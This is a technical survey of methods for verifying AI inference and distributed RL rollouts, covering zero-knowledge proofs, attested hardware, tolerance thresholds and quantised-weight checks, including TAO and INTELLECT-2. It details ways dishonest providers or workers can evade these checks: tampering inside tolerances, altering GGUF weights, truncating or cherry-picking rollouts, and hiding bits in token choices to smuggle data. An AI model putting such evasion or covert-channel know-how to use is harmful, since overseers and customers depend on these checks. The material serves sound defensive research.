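A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For a language model it works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights. This is a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, so the provider can't change them later.
2. It rewrites the model as equations over a finite field, meaning whole numbers modulo a prime.
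3. It computes the answer, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that they satisfy the equations.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. This usually takes seconds and doesn't require the weights.

The third step relies heavily on the sumcheck protocol, which proves the total of a long sum. Suppose the terms are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the provider claims that they add up to 17. It labels the terms with two binary digits, from 00 to 11, and writes a formula that gives the right term for each label but also accepts other numbers:

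$$f(x_1,x_2) = 3(1-x_1)(1-x_2) + 5(1-x_1)x_2 + 2x_1(1-x_2) + 7x_1x_2$$

Leaving out the modulus, the protocol has three steps:

1. The provider adds $f(x_1,0)$ and $f(x_1,1)$ and sends the result, $8 + x_1$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 9, add up to 17.
2. The verifier picks a random $x_1$, say 4, which gives 12. The provider sends $f(4,x_2) = 14x_2 - 1$. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are −1 and 13, add up to 12.
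3. The verifier picks a random $x_2$, say 3, which gives 41. The provider uses its commitment to prove that $f(4,3)$ is 41.

To claim a total of 18, the provider would have to send a different line in the first step, such as $8 + 2x_1$. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random $x_1$ almost certainly leaves the provider with another false claim. The last false claim contradicts the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages replaces the verifier's random numbers, so the provider can produce the whole proof alone.

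Each entry of a matrix product is such a sum. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proves a random combination of all the entries at once instead of proving each separately. For functions such as exponentials, the two parties agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. One table for all possible attention scores would be too large, so zkLLM splits each score into digits. For example, $e^{-345}$ equals $e^{-300} \times e^{-40} \times e^{-5}$, so three tables of ten entries can replace one of a thousand. zkLLM uses five digits with 65,536 possible values each.

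Proving takes far longer than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) attributes this partly to the arithmetic, since field elements have 31 to 256 bits and most provers cannot use a GPU's tensor cores. The provider also has to process every intermediate value again to commit to it, and these values can need much more memory than the model.

### Rounding in a finite field

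Arithmetic in a finite field is exact, and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Such arithmetic suits whole numbers but makes rounding awkward. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 divided by 2 is 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. To prove an ordinary division with rounding, the provider has to state the quotient and remainder separately and prove that the remainder is in the allowed range.

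An integer sum needs this only once, when the program scales the total, whereas a floating-point sum would need it at each of the hundreds of steps in which a tensor core adds products. Proof systems therefore usually replace floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones, which are integers with a fixed scale. zkLLM multiplies values by 65,536 and rounds them, so 0.3 becomes 19,661.

An integer total that exceeds the prime wraps around, which could let a false result satisfy the equations. *Sable* uses a prime of about 2.1 billion for speed, and its proofs include limits on the size of every quantity to prevent wraparound.

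In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that a proof over a finite field certifies a different computation from the one GPUs execute. They consider this difference acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove that particular GPU operations took place. In June 2026 they proposed proving bf16 arithmetic directly and estimated that a working version would take about three years.

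The size of the gap varies. Converting LLaMA-2-13B for zkLLM raised its perplexity only from 6.520 to 6.528. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B in *Sable* had 8.3% higher perplexity than the bf16 model, and its greedy token matched the bf16 model's at only 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores can change less than the wording does. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models stayed within 1.6 points of bf16 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

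A provider therefore can't easily serve the bf16 model and prove the integer one. If 86.3% of tokens match and the matches are independent, the two models agree on 20 tokens in a row only about 5% of the time. Song objects that an honest provider could then fail to produce a proof, and that the failure would reveal something about the hidden activations. Sable avoids this by requiring the provider to serve the integer model, so customers get an exact guarantee, but for a model slightly different from the original.

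### What zkLLM's 986 and 803 seconds measure

The most quoted performance figures come from zkLLM's test with LLaMA-2-13B on one A100. Sun and colleagues report that committing to the weights, which the provider has to do only once per model, took 986 seconds. Proving one forward pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds per token. The proof was 188 kilobytes, and checking it took 3.95 seconds.

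Karvonen and colleagues correctly describe the 803 seconds as the time to prove one forward pass, but repeat TOPLOC's estimate that 2,000 tokens would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. That estimate assumes both steps are repeated for every token. Since a finished text can go through the model in one pass, a proof for 2,000 tokens should take about 13 minutes, plus the time needed to prove that the provider chose the tokens correctly.

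Thirteen minutes is still too long for ordinary use. Faster hardware helps somewhat. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports running zkLLM on LLaMA-2-7B in 388 seconds, compared with 620 in the original paper.

### Full proofs in 2025 and 2026

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) presents a compiler that breaks a model into standard operations, proves each one and folds the proofs together. It supports 61 types of layer, so engineers don't have to design a new protocol for each kind of model. The compiler trades speed for this breadth, taking about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B according to Karvonen and colleagues.

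ZKTorch also needs a trusted setup, in which several parties jointly generate public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who knew the secret could forge proofs. The secret stays hidden as long as at least one party is honest.

Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with outside researchers, keeps the weights private and handles a model with 400 billion weights, though each token uses only 16 billion of them. Sable proves more about each answer but does not keep the weights private. The figures for FlashProve come from the comparison in *Sable*.

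| System | Model | Reported speed | What one proof covers | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on an A100 | one forward pass | yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 tokens a second on an H100 | by default, one greedy token after a text of 1,024 tokens | yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on an RTX PRO 6000 | a whole reply, with sampling and stopping | no |

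FlashProve's speed figure counts every token it processes, but its default proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token text, so one GPU checks about one output token every nine seconds. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but uses a looser test than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, and a provider could cut a reply short and still get a valid proof for the shorter version.

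Sable's proof covers these points and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. It is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 20,000 proofs are enough to leak a closed model, so Sable is meant for open models.

Proving still takes far more work than inference in both systems. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times, and Song reports that this is relative to prefill. Proving one request in a hundred would then add 70 to 95% to a provider's prefill costs. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as its own integer engine takes to compute them.

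The startup Attestable announced faster results in August 2026. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, handling one request at a time. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, notes that the company called these alpha results and that its system used integer matrix multiplication and at most 16,000 tokens of text.

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced an answer, but not which model that is. If the model's weights are public, anyone can compute the commitment from them and compare. The provider of a closed model could commit to a cheaper model than the one it advertises and still give a valid proof for every answer. An auditor could guard against this by testing the model and requiring proofs for the test answers under the same commitment. Customers also have to trust the software. FlashProve's researchers used the proof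 checker Lean to prove its protocol secure, but they only tested the programs that implement it.

### Proving only a sample

A provider can save most of the cost by committing to the whole computation and proving only the parts that the verifier picks afterwards. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, published such a method in February 2026:

1. The provider runs the model normally, commits to the activations of every layer, and sends one short commitment with the answer.
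2. The verifier chooses some layers and some entries within them.
3. The provider reveals those entries and their inputs, and proves that they match the commitment.
4. The verifier recomputes the entries from its own copy of the weights and accepts small differences.

With LLaMA-2-13B, the provider needed an extra 98.6 milliseconds after an inference of about ten seconds, an overhead of 0.97%. The verifier needed 12 milliseconds and no GPU. The method detected 96% of the tested attacks, many of which Baser and colleagues had designed to leave the last layer almost unchanged. TOPLOC, which examines only that layer, detected 83%.

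Baser and colleagues state that the method does not prove that the full inference is correct. It can miss a change in a layer that the verifier doesn't select or a change small enough to fall within the tolerance. It also depends on a trusted setup, and it doesn't help customers of closed models because the verifier needs the weights.

The choice of which layers to check also matters. Baser and colleagues rank layers by how strongly they expect each one to affect the output. If the verifier always checks only the top-ranked layers, a provider who knows the ranking can alter the others without risk of detection. Choosing layers at random part of the time gives every layer some chance of being checked.

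In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider instead opens the activations along a path of neurons through the network. For LLaMA-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. The customer holds only a commitment to the model, so each 3.4-megabyte proof has to include the weights along the path, which reveals a little of the model.

Song's FlashProve-Next combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and works with ordinary floating-point inference. The provider records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation as the model runs, and later proves that randomly chosen blocks were correct to within the rounding error of a single operation. Because each block starts from its recorded inputs, rounding errors do not build up from layer to layer, and an honest provider can keep its normal kernels.

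The provider produces these proofs alone, so it could retry in secret until the random checks missed its cheating. Song assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half the computation is false, 105 random checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of the attempts succeeds is about 2⁻⁴¹. If the false share is below the default limit of one half, the system gives no guarantee. The proofs also still require a lot of computation, at 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights.

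### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that keeps the machine's owner from reading or changing the program inside. The chip can also sign a statement of what it is running, a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes the software it loads. The inference program can hash the weights in the same way.
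3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old statement.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the promised program and weights.

The verifier needs only the expected hashes, so the provider can keep its weights secret. Rounding differences don't matter because nobody repeats the computation. The chip can use any kernel, batch size and reduction order, and its output counts as correct because the approved program produced it.

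Attestation also adds little work, because the chip runs the model once in the ordinary way. The main overhead is transferring data between the CPU and the GPU. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast, whereas full proofs take tens of times as long as inference. A provider that wants to cover every answer therefore needs far less computation with attestation than with proofs.

According to Song, the security of attested hardware depends on the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing or power use. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted hardware through side channels and physical access. noze notes that Nvidia's threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This gap is serious here because the provider under suspicion may own the machine and be able to open it.

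Governments may also be unwilling to rely on a rival's chipmaker. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an international agreement cannot depend on the products of a few companies, and estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

Even on a secure chip, a matching hash shows only which program the machine loaded. The attestation is still valid if the program has a bug or accepts hidden instructions that the hashes don't cover, so someone the customer trusts has to inspect the program and publish its hash. The provider could also keep one attested machine for inspections and send ordinary requests to a cheaper one. To prevent this, the approved program has to create its own signing key inside the protected environment, include the public key in the attestation, and sign every answer together with its prompt.

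## How much tampering fits inside a tolerance

A verifier who accepts a range of results as honest noise will also accept a dishonest result that falls inside the range. Supporters of exact matching, such as Cankaya, think this is enough reason to avoid tolerances, because a cheating provider can always stay within the limit and blame rounding. Defenders of tolerances reply that honest noise is so small that a provider confined to the same range can neither save money nor change answers in a useful way.

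A cheating provider can change a sum much more than rounding errors of the same size, because rounding errors are roughly random in direction and the provider can choose the direction. Suppose each of 4,096 terms in a sum is off by 0.001. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically change the total by about 0.001 × √4,096, or 0.064. If the provider makes them all positive, the total changes by 4.096, which is 64 times as much, even though each term is still off by only 0.001.

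### TAO: a tolerance for every operation

Checking every step of the computation, not only the result, leaves a cheater less room. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, EuroSys 2026) describes a system that does this, with a separate tolerance for each operation in a model, such as one matrix multiplication or one normalisation. The models tested had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations.

TAO uses theoretical bounds and measured thresholds. The theoretical bounds follow from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. A single fp32 addition has a relative error of at most $u = 2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006. If $s$ is the exact sum of $n$ terms and $\hat s$ is the computed one, then

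$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma_{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{ku}{1-ku}$$

This worst-case bound assumes that every addition has the maximum error in the same direction. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, a smaller bound, which replaces $\gamma_k$ with roughly $4u\sqrt{k}$, holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 additions, the worst-case factor is 0.00024 and the probabilistic one is 0.000015, a sixteenth as large. Both bounds depend on the sizes of the terms rather than their total, so they are loosest where large terms cancel.

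Yao and colleagues set the measured thresholds by running 50 inputs through each model on four Nvidia GPUs (an A100, an H100, an RTX 4090 and an RTX 6000) and comparing every operation's output between each pair. They recorded the median difference, the largest difference and many percentiles in between. For each of these, they took the highest value across all GPU pairs and inputs and tripled it as a safety margin. A provider has to stay below all the limits at once, so it can't, for example, move every entry by as much as the largest honest difference, because the median would then be too high.

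In tests on two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. Most differences in Qwen3-8B were between a millionth and a hundred-thousandth, while most bounds were between a thousandth and a hundredth. The gap was much smaller for ResNet-152, an image classifier, where the differences and the bounds were both around a hundred-thousandth.

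Checking thousands of operations for every request would be expensive, so TAO checks them only if someone objects:

1. The provider runs the model and publishes hashes of the weights, the input and the output. It also puts down a deposit.
2. For a fixed period, anyone may re-run the model. A challenger whose output differs by more than the measured thresholds can open a dispute.
3. The provider divides the model's operations into consecutive slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes them and picks the first slice whose output is outside the thresholds. They divide that slice again, and continue until they reach a single operation whose inputs they both accept.
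4. If the provider's output for that operation breaks the theoretical bound, the provider loses its deposit. If it doesn't, a committee runs the operation on its own machines and votes on whether the output is within the measured thresholds.

Verde searches for a disputed operation in much the same way, but it needs identical bits at every step. TAO can tolerate small differences because each comparison starts from agreed inputs, so differences from earlier layers don't build up. A dispute over Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds when each round split the disputed slice in two, and the challenger did between 0.46 and 1.00 times the arithmetic of one forward pass. For BERT-large, splitting into 12 slices instead of two cut the rounds from about 11 to about three. When nobody objects, the only slowdown comes from the software settings TAO requires, which slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

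The tighter thresholds require more trust. Anyone can check a theoretical bound, but the vote on measured thresholds is only reliable if most of the committee is honest.

### Attacks on TAO

Yao and colleagues also simulated a provider who knew the weights and all the limits. The provider altered intermediate results within those limits to make the model predict a chosen alternative. The table shows how often this succeeded. The ranges cover alternatives the model had originally ranked from fairly high to very low.

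| Limit on the provider | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds, with the safety margin of three | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bounds | 0% | 0% | 0.6 to 2.4% |
| Worst-case bounds | 14.6 to 58.6% | 0% | 6.4 to 12.6% |

The paper's summary gives 2.4% as the highest attack success rate under theoretical bounds, but this figure is for the probabilistic version. True worst-case bounds are much looser, and a verifier using them alone would have accepted more than half of the attacks in one group. The measured thresholds stopped all 1,250 attempts on each model. They also caused no disputes in 1,000 honest runs, so the false positive rate is probably below 0.3%.

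This is the best evidence so far for tolerances, but it has important gaps. Yao and colleagues picked each alternative at random from one fifth of the possible predictions. For Qwen3-8B, even alternatives from the closest fifth were about 18 logits behind the leading token on average. The failed attacks still narrowed the gap by about two logits on average, which makes the alternative more than seven times as likely relative to the leader. Cooper and colleagues' measurements show that the second-choice token is often much less than two logits behind. The 0% success rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack would fail for a provider who only wants to replace a word with the model's second choice.

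All the tests also used fp32, while most providers use bf16 or lower precision. Rounding in bf16 is 65,536 times coarser, so honest machines would differ by more and the thresholds would have to be wider. The theoretical bounds assume rounding to the nearest value, but Nvidia's tensor cores drop surplus bits instead. The probabilistic bound requires rounding errors to average zero, and dropping bits doesn't guarantee that.

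Yao and colleagues argue that even a successful attack of this kind would not pay, because finding the right alterations costs far more than running the model honestly. For a provider who simply uses a cheaper model, they calculate the penalty needed to make honesty the better choice:

$$\text{penalty} > \frac{\text{saving}}{d - \varepsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the chance of catching the cheat and $\varepsilon$ is the false positive rate. If verifiers check 5% of requests and almost never miss a cheat or accuse an honest provider, the penalty must be about 20 times what the provider saves by cheating. If half of the cheats fall within the tolerance, the penalty must be about 40 times the saving. A loose tolerance therefore raises the penalty needed to deter cheating, but deterrence is still possible.

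*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also combines a tolerance with deposits, in a network of independent GPU owners. Several verifiers repeat the computation and commit to their activations before a random draw decides which entries to compare. Statistical tests, with thresholds set from measurements on real hardware, separate noise from cheating. The network assigns each part of the model to a group of machines with the same configuration, which should keep the noise low. Wang and colleagues estimate that verification costs about 1% as much as inference, far less than Erdil's figures imply for well-run services.

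### What happens when many kinds of hardware count as honest

A tolerance has to be wide enough for the noisiest setup the verifier accepts. The table shows how much this can matter, using results from Karvonen and colleagues for Qwen3-30B-A3B with a verifier that always ran vLLM on one H200. Their Token-DiFR score measures how far the provider's token falls behind the verifier's own choice under a shared seed. The last column counts tokens that the verifier's sampling filters would have excluded, which the gaps leave out.

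| Provider's setup | Gap exceeded by one token in 1,000 | Tokens outside the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| Honest, four H200s | 0.72 | 0.11% |
| Honest, four A100s | 0.75 | 0.12% |
| Honest, one A100 | 4.02 | 0.11% |
| Honest, one H200 with Hugging Face's program | 5.24 | 0.24% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, one H200 | 0.21 | 0.40% |
| 8-bit key-value cache, one H200 | 1.80 | 0.40% |
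| 4-bit weights, one H200 | 3.07 | 1.14% |

An honest provider with a single A100 looks worse on rare large gaps than a dishonest one running 4-bit weights on an H200. The average score over many tokens still distinguishes them, even when all the honest vLLM setups are pooled.

The temperature change was too small for this method to detect, with an AUC of 0.4975 at a 1% false positive rate. The provider in this test used the same hardware and software as the verifier, so it produced almost no noise of its own. The higher temperature added less to its score than using an A100 adds to an honest provider's. A provider whose machine closely matches the verifier's can tamper the most without being detected, because it can use the part of the tolerance meant for differences in hardware.

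With matched setups, a few thousand tokens were enough to reveal the temperature change. Pooling did little harm for the two models other than Qwen3-30B-A3B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 99.9th percentile gap was between 0.12 and 0.15 in all five honest setups. Qwen3-30B-A3B is the only mixture-of-experts model of the three, so routing may make it noisier, but one model isn't enough to tell.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that the verifier can still detect these small deviations by combining the scores differently, for example by keeping only the largest gaps. Their published example is the simulated sampling bug, but the table suggests that the idea would work for temperature too. In 10,000 tokens, the higher temperature puts about 40 outside the filters, compared with 11 or 12 for the noisiest honest vLLM setups. Counting these tokens would show the difference, while averaging mixes them with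 ordinary rounding noise. Cross-entropy also detects the temperature change.

Each such score works best for one kind of change, so the verifier has to run several, and the false positives add up. Five independent tests that each flag 1% of honest batches would together flag almost 5%, unless the verifier requires stronger evidence before each test flags a batch. The verifier also can't include a score for a change nobody has thought of. Tampering within the tolerance is harder to prevent with fixed thresholds, as the small margin between fp8 and bf16 in TOPLOC shows.

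### Faults no larger than one spacing

Making the tolerance as small as possible does not remove the problem. In the follow-up study on int8 kernels, Chen introduced faults into a reference version of an int8 layer to see which a set of checks would catch. Five were in the rescaling after the integer sum, such as rounding a scale too early, rounding twice or cutting off digits instead of rounding. Two broke the conditions that make the integer sum exact, one gave the two kernels different inputs, and a control changed nothing.

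Chen applied these cases to all 196 linear layers of Qwen3-1.7B, with ordinary and power-of-two scales. Chen tested most of the faults at three levels, affecting one element, 1% of elements or all elements. This gave 8,232 combinations in total. With ordinary scales, the checks allowed two kernels' outputs to differ by one bf16 spacing. That is the smallest tolerance that lets untampered kernels pass, but one spacing can be as much as 0.8% of a value.

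The checks missed four of the five rescaling faults in all 4,704 of their combinations. In many of these the fault didn't change the output, and in the rest the largest change was always exactly one spacing, the same as an honest difference. Different inputs led to differences of up to 35,571 spacings, and the checks caught every case.

Cutting off digits was the exception among the rescaling faults. With ordinary scales, it changed the output in 478 combinations and the checks caught none of them, whereas with power-of-two scales the checks caught all 494 combinations in which it changed the output. Honest kernels have to agree exactly when the scales are powers of two, so Chen could set the tolerance to zero. These scales also make at least two of the other faults harmless, because they remove the intermediate rounding that those faults alter.

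The study doesn't show that a provider could do damage within a tolerance of one spacing, because Chen did not measure how the faults affect a model's answers. One of the faults only multiplies the scales in a different order, which an honest provider's kernel might also do. Chen also chose which faults to test, so the results can prove that the checks miss some faults but not how many.

### Altered weights in quantised files

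The same dispute arises over the weights. Many people run models on their own computers from files in GGUF, the format that the program llama.cpp uses. Usually someone other than the model's developer makes these files by quantising the original weights. The developer may sign the original, but the signature doesn't cover the quantised copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines whether a verifier can repeat the quantisation and get the same file.

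If the provider and the verifier download the same altered file, their outputs can match to the last bit, so comparing them will not reveal the alteration.

Two honest people can get different files when they quantise the same weights. The quantisation program divides the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each. If the compiler merges multiplications with the additions that follow them, the rounding changes. This can lead the search to a different scale, which can change the codes. Liu and Tsai quantised one model on an ARM machine and an x86 machine with default settings, and the files differed in three of four formats. When they turned off the merging, all four matched. The setting made no measurable difference to quality in their test, where perplexity differed by 0.06%.

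They then looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, of which 198 contained suitable files. None recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings. Only 19 named the llama.cpp release. This is partly because the GGUF format has no field for this information.

Files can still be reproduced when some records are missing. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published descriptions alone. After they supplied the compiler setting and the exact format of each weight matrix, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on the x86 machine. The eighth came from an older release, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it.

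A verifier who doesn't know how a file was built has to allow for several possible builds. In the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 1.4% of a standard deviation (the usual spread of the weights in a matrix). Moving a weight's code by one step typically changes the weight by 27% of a standard deviation, about 20 times as much. Liu and Tsai therefore counted only the weights that had moved by more than 10% of a standard deviation. When they knew which two builds they were comparing, they could detect random one-step edits to as few as 0.02% of the weights. When they had to allow for five pairs of builds, the smallest share they could detect rose to about 0.2%, so about two million of the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights could be altered without being detected.

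These limits apply to edits in random places, and targeted edits can evade such statistics.

An exact rebuild would expose any edit. Spot checks work against a provider who cheats on a fixed share of requests, but a file may have only one altered block, and the verifier has to rebuild 95% of the file to find it with 95% probability. Exact matching won't detect malicious original weights, though, because an honest quantisation of them will pass.

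### Harmless and harmful deviations

The size of a deviation is a poor measure of the harm it does. A change of chip can alter the wording of most long answers without affecting their quality, while a few well-chosen edits can do harm and cause little deviation. Whether a tolerance is good enough therefore depends on what the provider wants to gain by tampering.

A provider who saves money by using cheaper arithmetic has little control over the size of the resulting deviation. In this case the evidence mostly supports using tolerances. A verifier can detect a different model or 4-bit weights even when it accepts several kinds of hardware. 8-bit arithmetic is harder to detect because its deviations look most like noise, and Erdil estimates that it nearly halves the provider's costs. A carelessly set tolerance can therefore let a provider save a lot of money, even if customers would hardly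 notice a difference in the answers. A verifier with a well-chosen score can still detect 8-bit arithmetic from a few thousand tokens.

Changing the content of answers is harder to rule out. TAO's measured thresholds prevented large changes to a prediction, but small changes were not tested. Liu and Tsai measured the harm from one simple, uniform change to a file's weights. A version that stayed within the limits for all their statistics raised perplexity by only 0.29%, and one strong enough to ruin the model was far outside them. This is reassuring about crude tampering, but not about edits aimed at particular answers.

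For rival governments, any unexplained freedom in a provider's output may be harmful. If a provider can choose between two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions, roughly the share at which honest machines disagree, it can hide about 20 bits in every 1,000 tokens. At that rate, smuggling out an 8-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight would take more than six trillion tokens, but a short message would fit in a single long answer. An inspector may not be able to ignore this risk as a customer can, and only exact matching removes it entirely.

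An experiment could settle the rest of the dispute. The verifier would first set thresholds that give a 1% false positive rate across all the chips and programs a real network accepts, at the precision providers sell. Independent attackers who know the thresholds would then use the least noisy setup to try to get what a cheater wants, such as lower costs or answers that favour a certain product. The researchers would measure the same things for honest providers who merely switched chips. If the attackers could achieve no more than such a switch does by accident, the defenders of tolerances would be right in practice. If they regularly achieved more, verifiers would need exact matching wherever that kind of cheating matters.

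No study here has done all of this. Yao and colleagues came closest, with fixed thresholds and a fully informed attacker, but they used fp32 and mostly distant alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues pooled realistic hardware, but most of their faulty providers did not try to avoid detection. In a study that did all of this, one successful attack would prove that an attacker can exploit the tolerance, but a failed attack would leave open whether a better attacker could succeed.

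## What a passed check says about a rollout used for training

A developer who buys rollouts from strangers uses them to change a model's weights, so a bad rollout that gets through can do lasting damage. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. With remote workers, one round goes as follows:

1. The trainer, a cluster that the developer controls, sends out the model's current weights.
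2. Each worker loads the weights, takes a problem from a shared set and generates several answers to it.
3. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The trainer updates the weights and sends them out again.

GRPO, the most common algorithm for reasoning models, compares each answer with the others to the same problem. If the $G$ answers have rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, answer $i$ gets an advantage of

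$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

Most of the computation goes into generating answers. In *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's report on training a model with 32 billion weights, the workers that generated answers did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the trainer. These workers don't need to communicate with each other, so they can be anywhere.

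### Ways a rollout can be bad

A worker may use an old checkpoint (an earlier version of the weights) to avoid downloading the new one. This seems to do little harm. When Prime Intellect trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on rollouts up to four steps old, the model's rewards rose as fast as with fresh rollouts.

The use of an old checkpoint is also hard to detect. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of a model's bf16 weights don't change from one training step to the next, because most updates are too small to reach the next representable number. Over eight steps, more than 98% stay the same. A verifier who tolerates differences between chips may well miss such a small change.

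A worker may also generate the answers with a smaller model. INTELLECT-2's trainer computes token probabilities with its own current weights, as if the current model had generated the text. The update therefore trains the model on the smaller model's tokens without correcting for the difference between the two models.

If workers could choose their own problems, they might pick easy ones or repeat old ones. When every answer to a problem is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In one of Prime Intellect's tests, rewards barely rose until the researchers removed problems that were too easy or too hard.

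Finally, a worker may invent part of the text. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a network that pays volunteers for rollouts. Some volunteers wrote the answer into the first few tokens of their responses, which made the responses much shorter because the model no longer had to reason its way to the answer.

### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and trained it on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems. Anyone could contribute GPUs. Rollouts reached the trainer in five steps:

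1. The trainer sent each new checkpoint (62 gigabytes) through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average. Each worker hashed its copy and discarded it if the hash was wrong, so a damaged download would not get an honest worker punished.
2. The worker generated answers in vLLM. Its CPU made the TOPLOC fingerprints while the GPU kept working, which slowed generation by about 1%.
3. The worker uploaded a file of rollouts, and an entry on a shared ledger alerted the verifiers.
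4. A trusted verifier checked a random part of the submitted data, usually within a minute.
5. The trainer read the files that passed. If a file failed, the system penalised the worker and removed it from the pool.

Each round used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 problems. A run with short answers had enough verified answers 22 minutes after the weights went out, and the main run had enough after 29 minutes.

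TOPLOC covers only the model's computation, so the verifiers also checked other things:

- **Sampling.** They ran the test for improbable tokens, which can reveal text from a smaller model.
- **Length.** An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that had a probability above 0.1. Without this rule, workers could save money by cutting answers short.
- **Choice of problem.** A seed made from the worker's address, the training step and its number of submissions determined which problems it got. The verifier repeated the draw.
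- **Values and format.** Rewards and other reported numbers had to lie within set limits, and the trainer had to be able to load the file.

The length rule is only approximate. An honest model with a 5% chance of stopping at some point will sometimes stop there, and the rule will reject its answer. A dishonest worker can pass the rule by stopping anywhere the probability of stopping is above 10%.

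A worker could also pass all these checks by choosing which genuine answers to submit. Suppose half of a model's answers take 2,000 tokens and half take 10,000, and workers earn a fixed amount per answer. An honest worker generates 6,000 tokens per answer on average. A worker that abandons any answer still unfinished after 2,000 tokens and tries again generates an average of only 4,000 per submitted answer. Every answer it submits is a real sample from the right model, but the trainer never receives the long ones.

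Prime Intellect does not report how many files failed or how many workers it removed. The trained model scored 78.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B. It scored slightly lower than QwQ-32B on a test of following instructions. Training with untrusted workers can evidently work, but we can't tell from these results how many workers tried to cheat or how many succeeded.

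### SYNTHETIC-2 and later runs

The SYNTHETIC-2 project, which Prime Intellect launched in June 2025, produced data for later training instead of updating a model as it ran. Large models wrote worked solutions for other models to imitate, and smaller models' success rates indicated how hard each problem was. A false rollout could therefore add a bad example or give a problem the wrong difficulty rating.

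The verifiers checked each worker's layers separately only if the group's final activations failed. This is reasonable for large faults, which usually change the final result. But a worker could alter its layers slightly and escape the closer check if the final activations stayed within the tolerance.

The sampling check in TOPLOC's second version relied on reproducible random numbers. If workers couldn't choose the seed, this would stop them from abandoning long answers, because a second attempt would produce much the same text.

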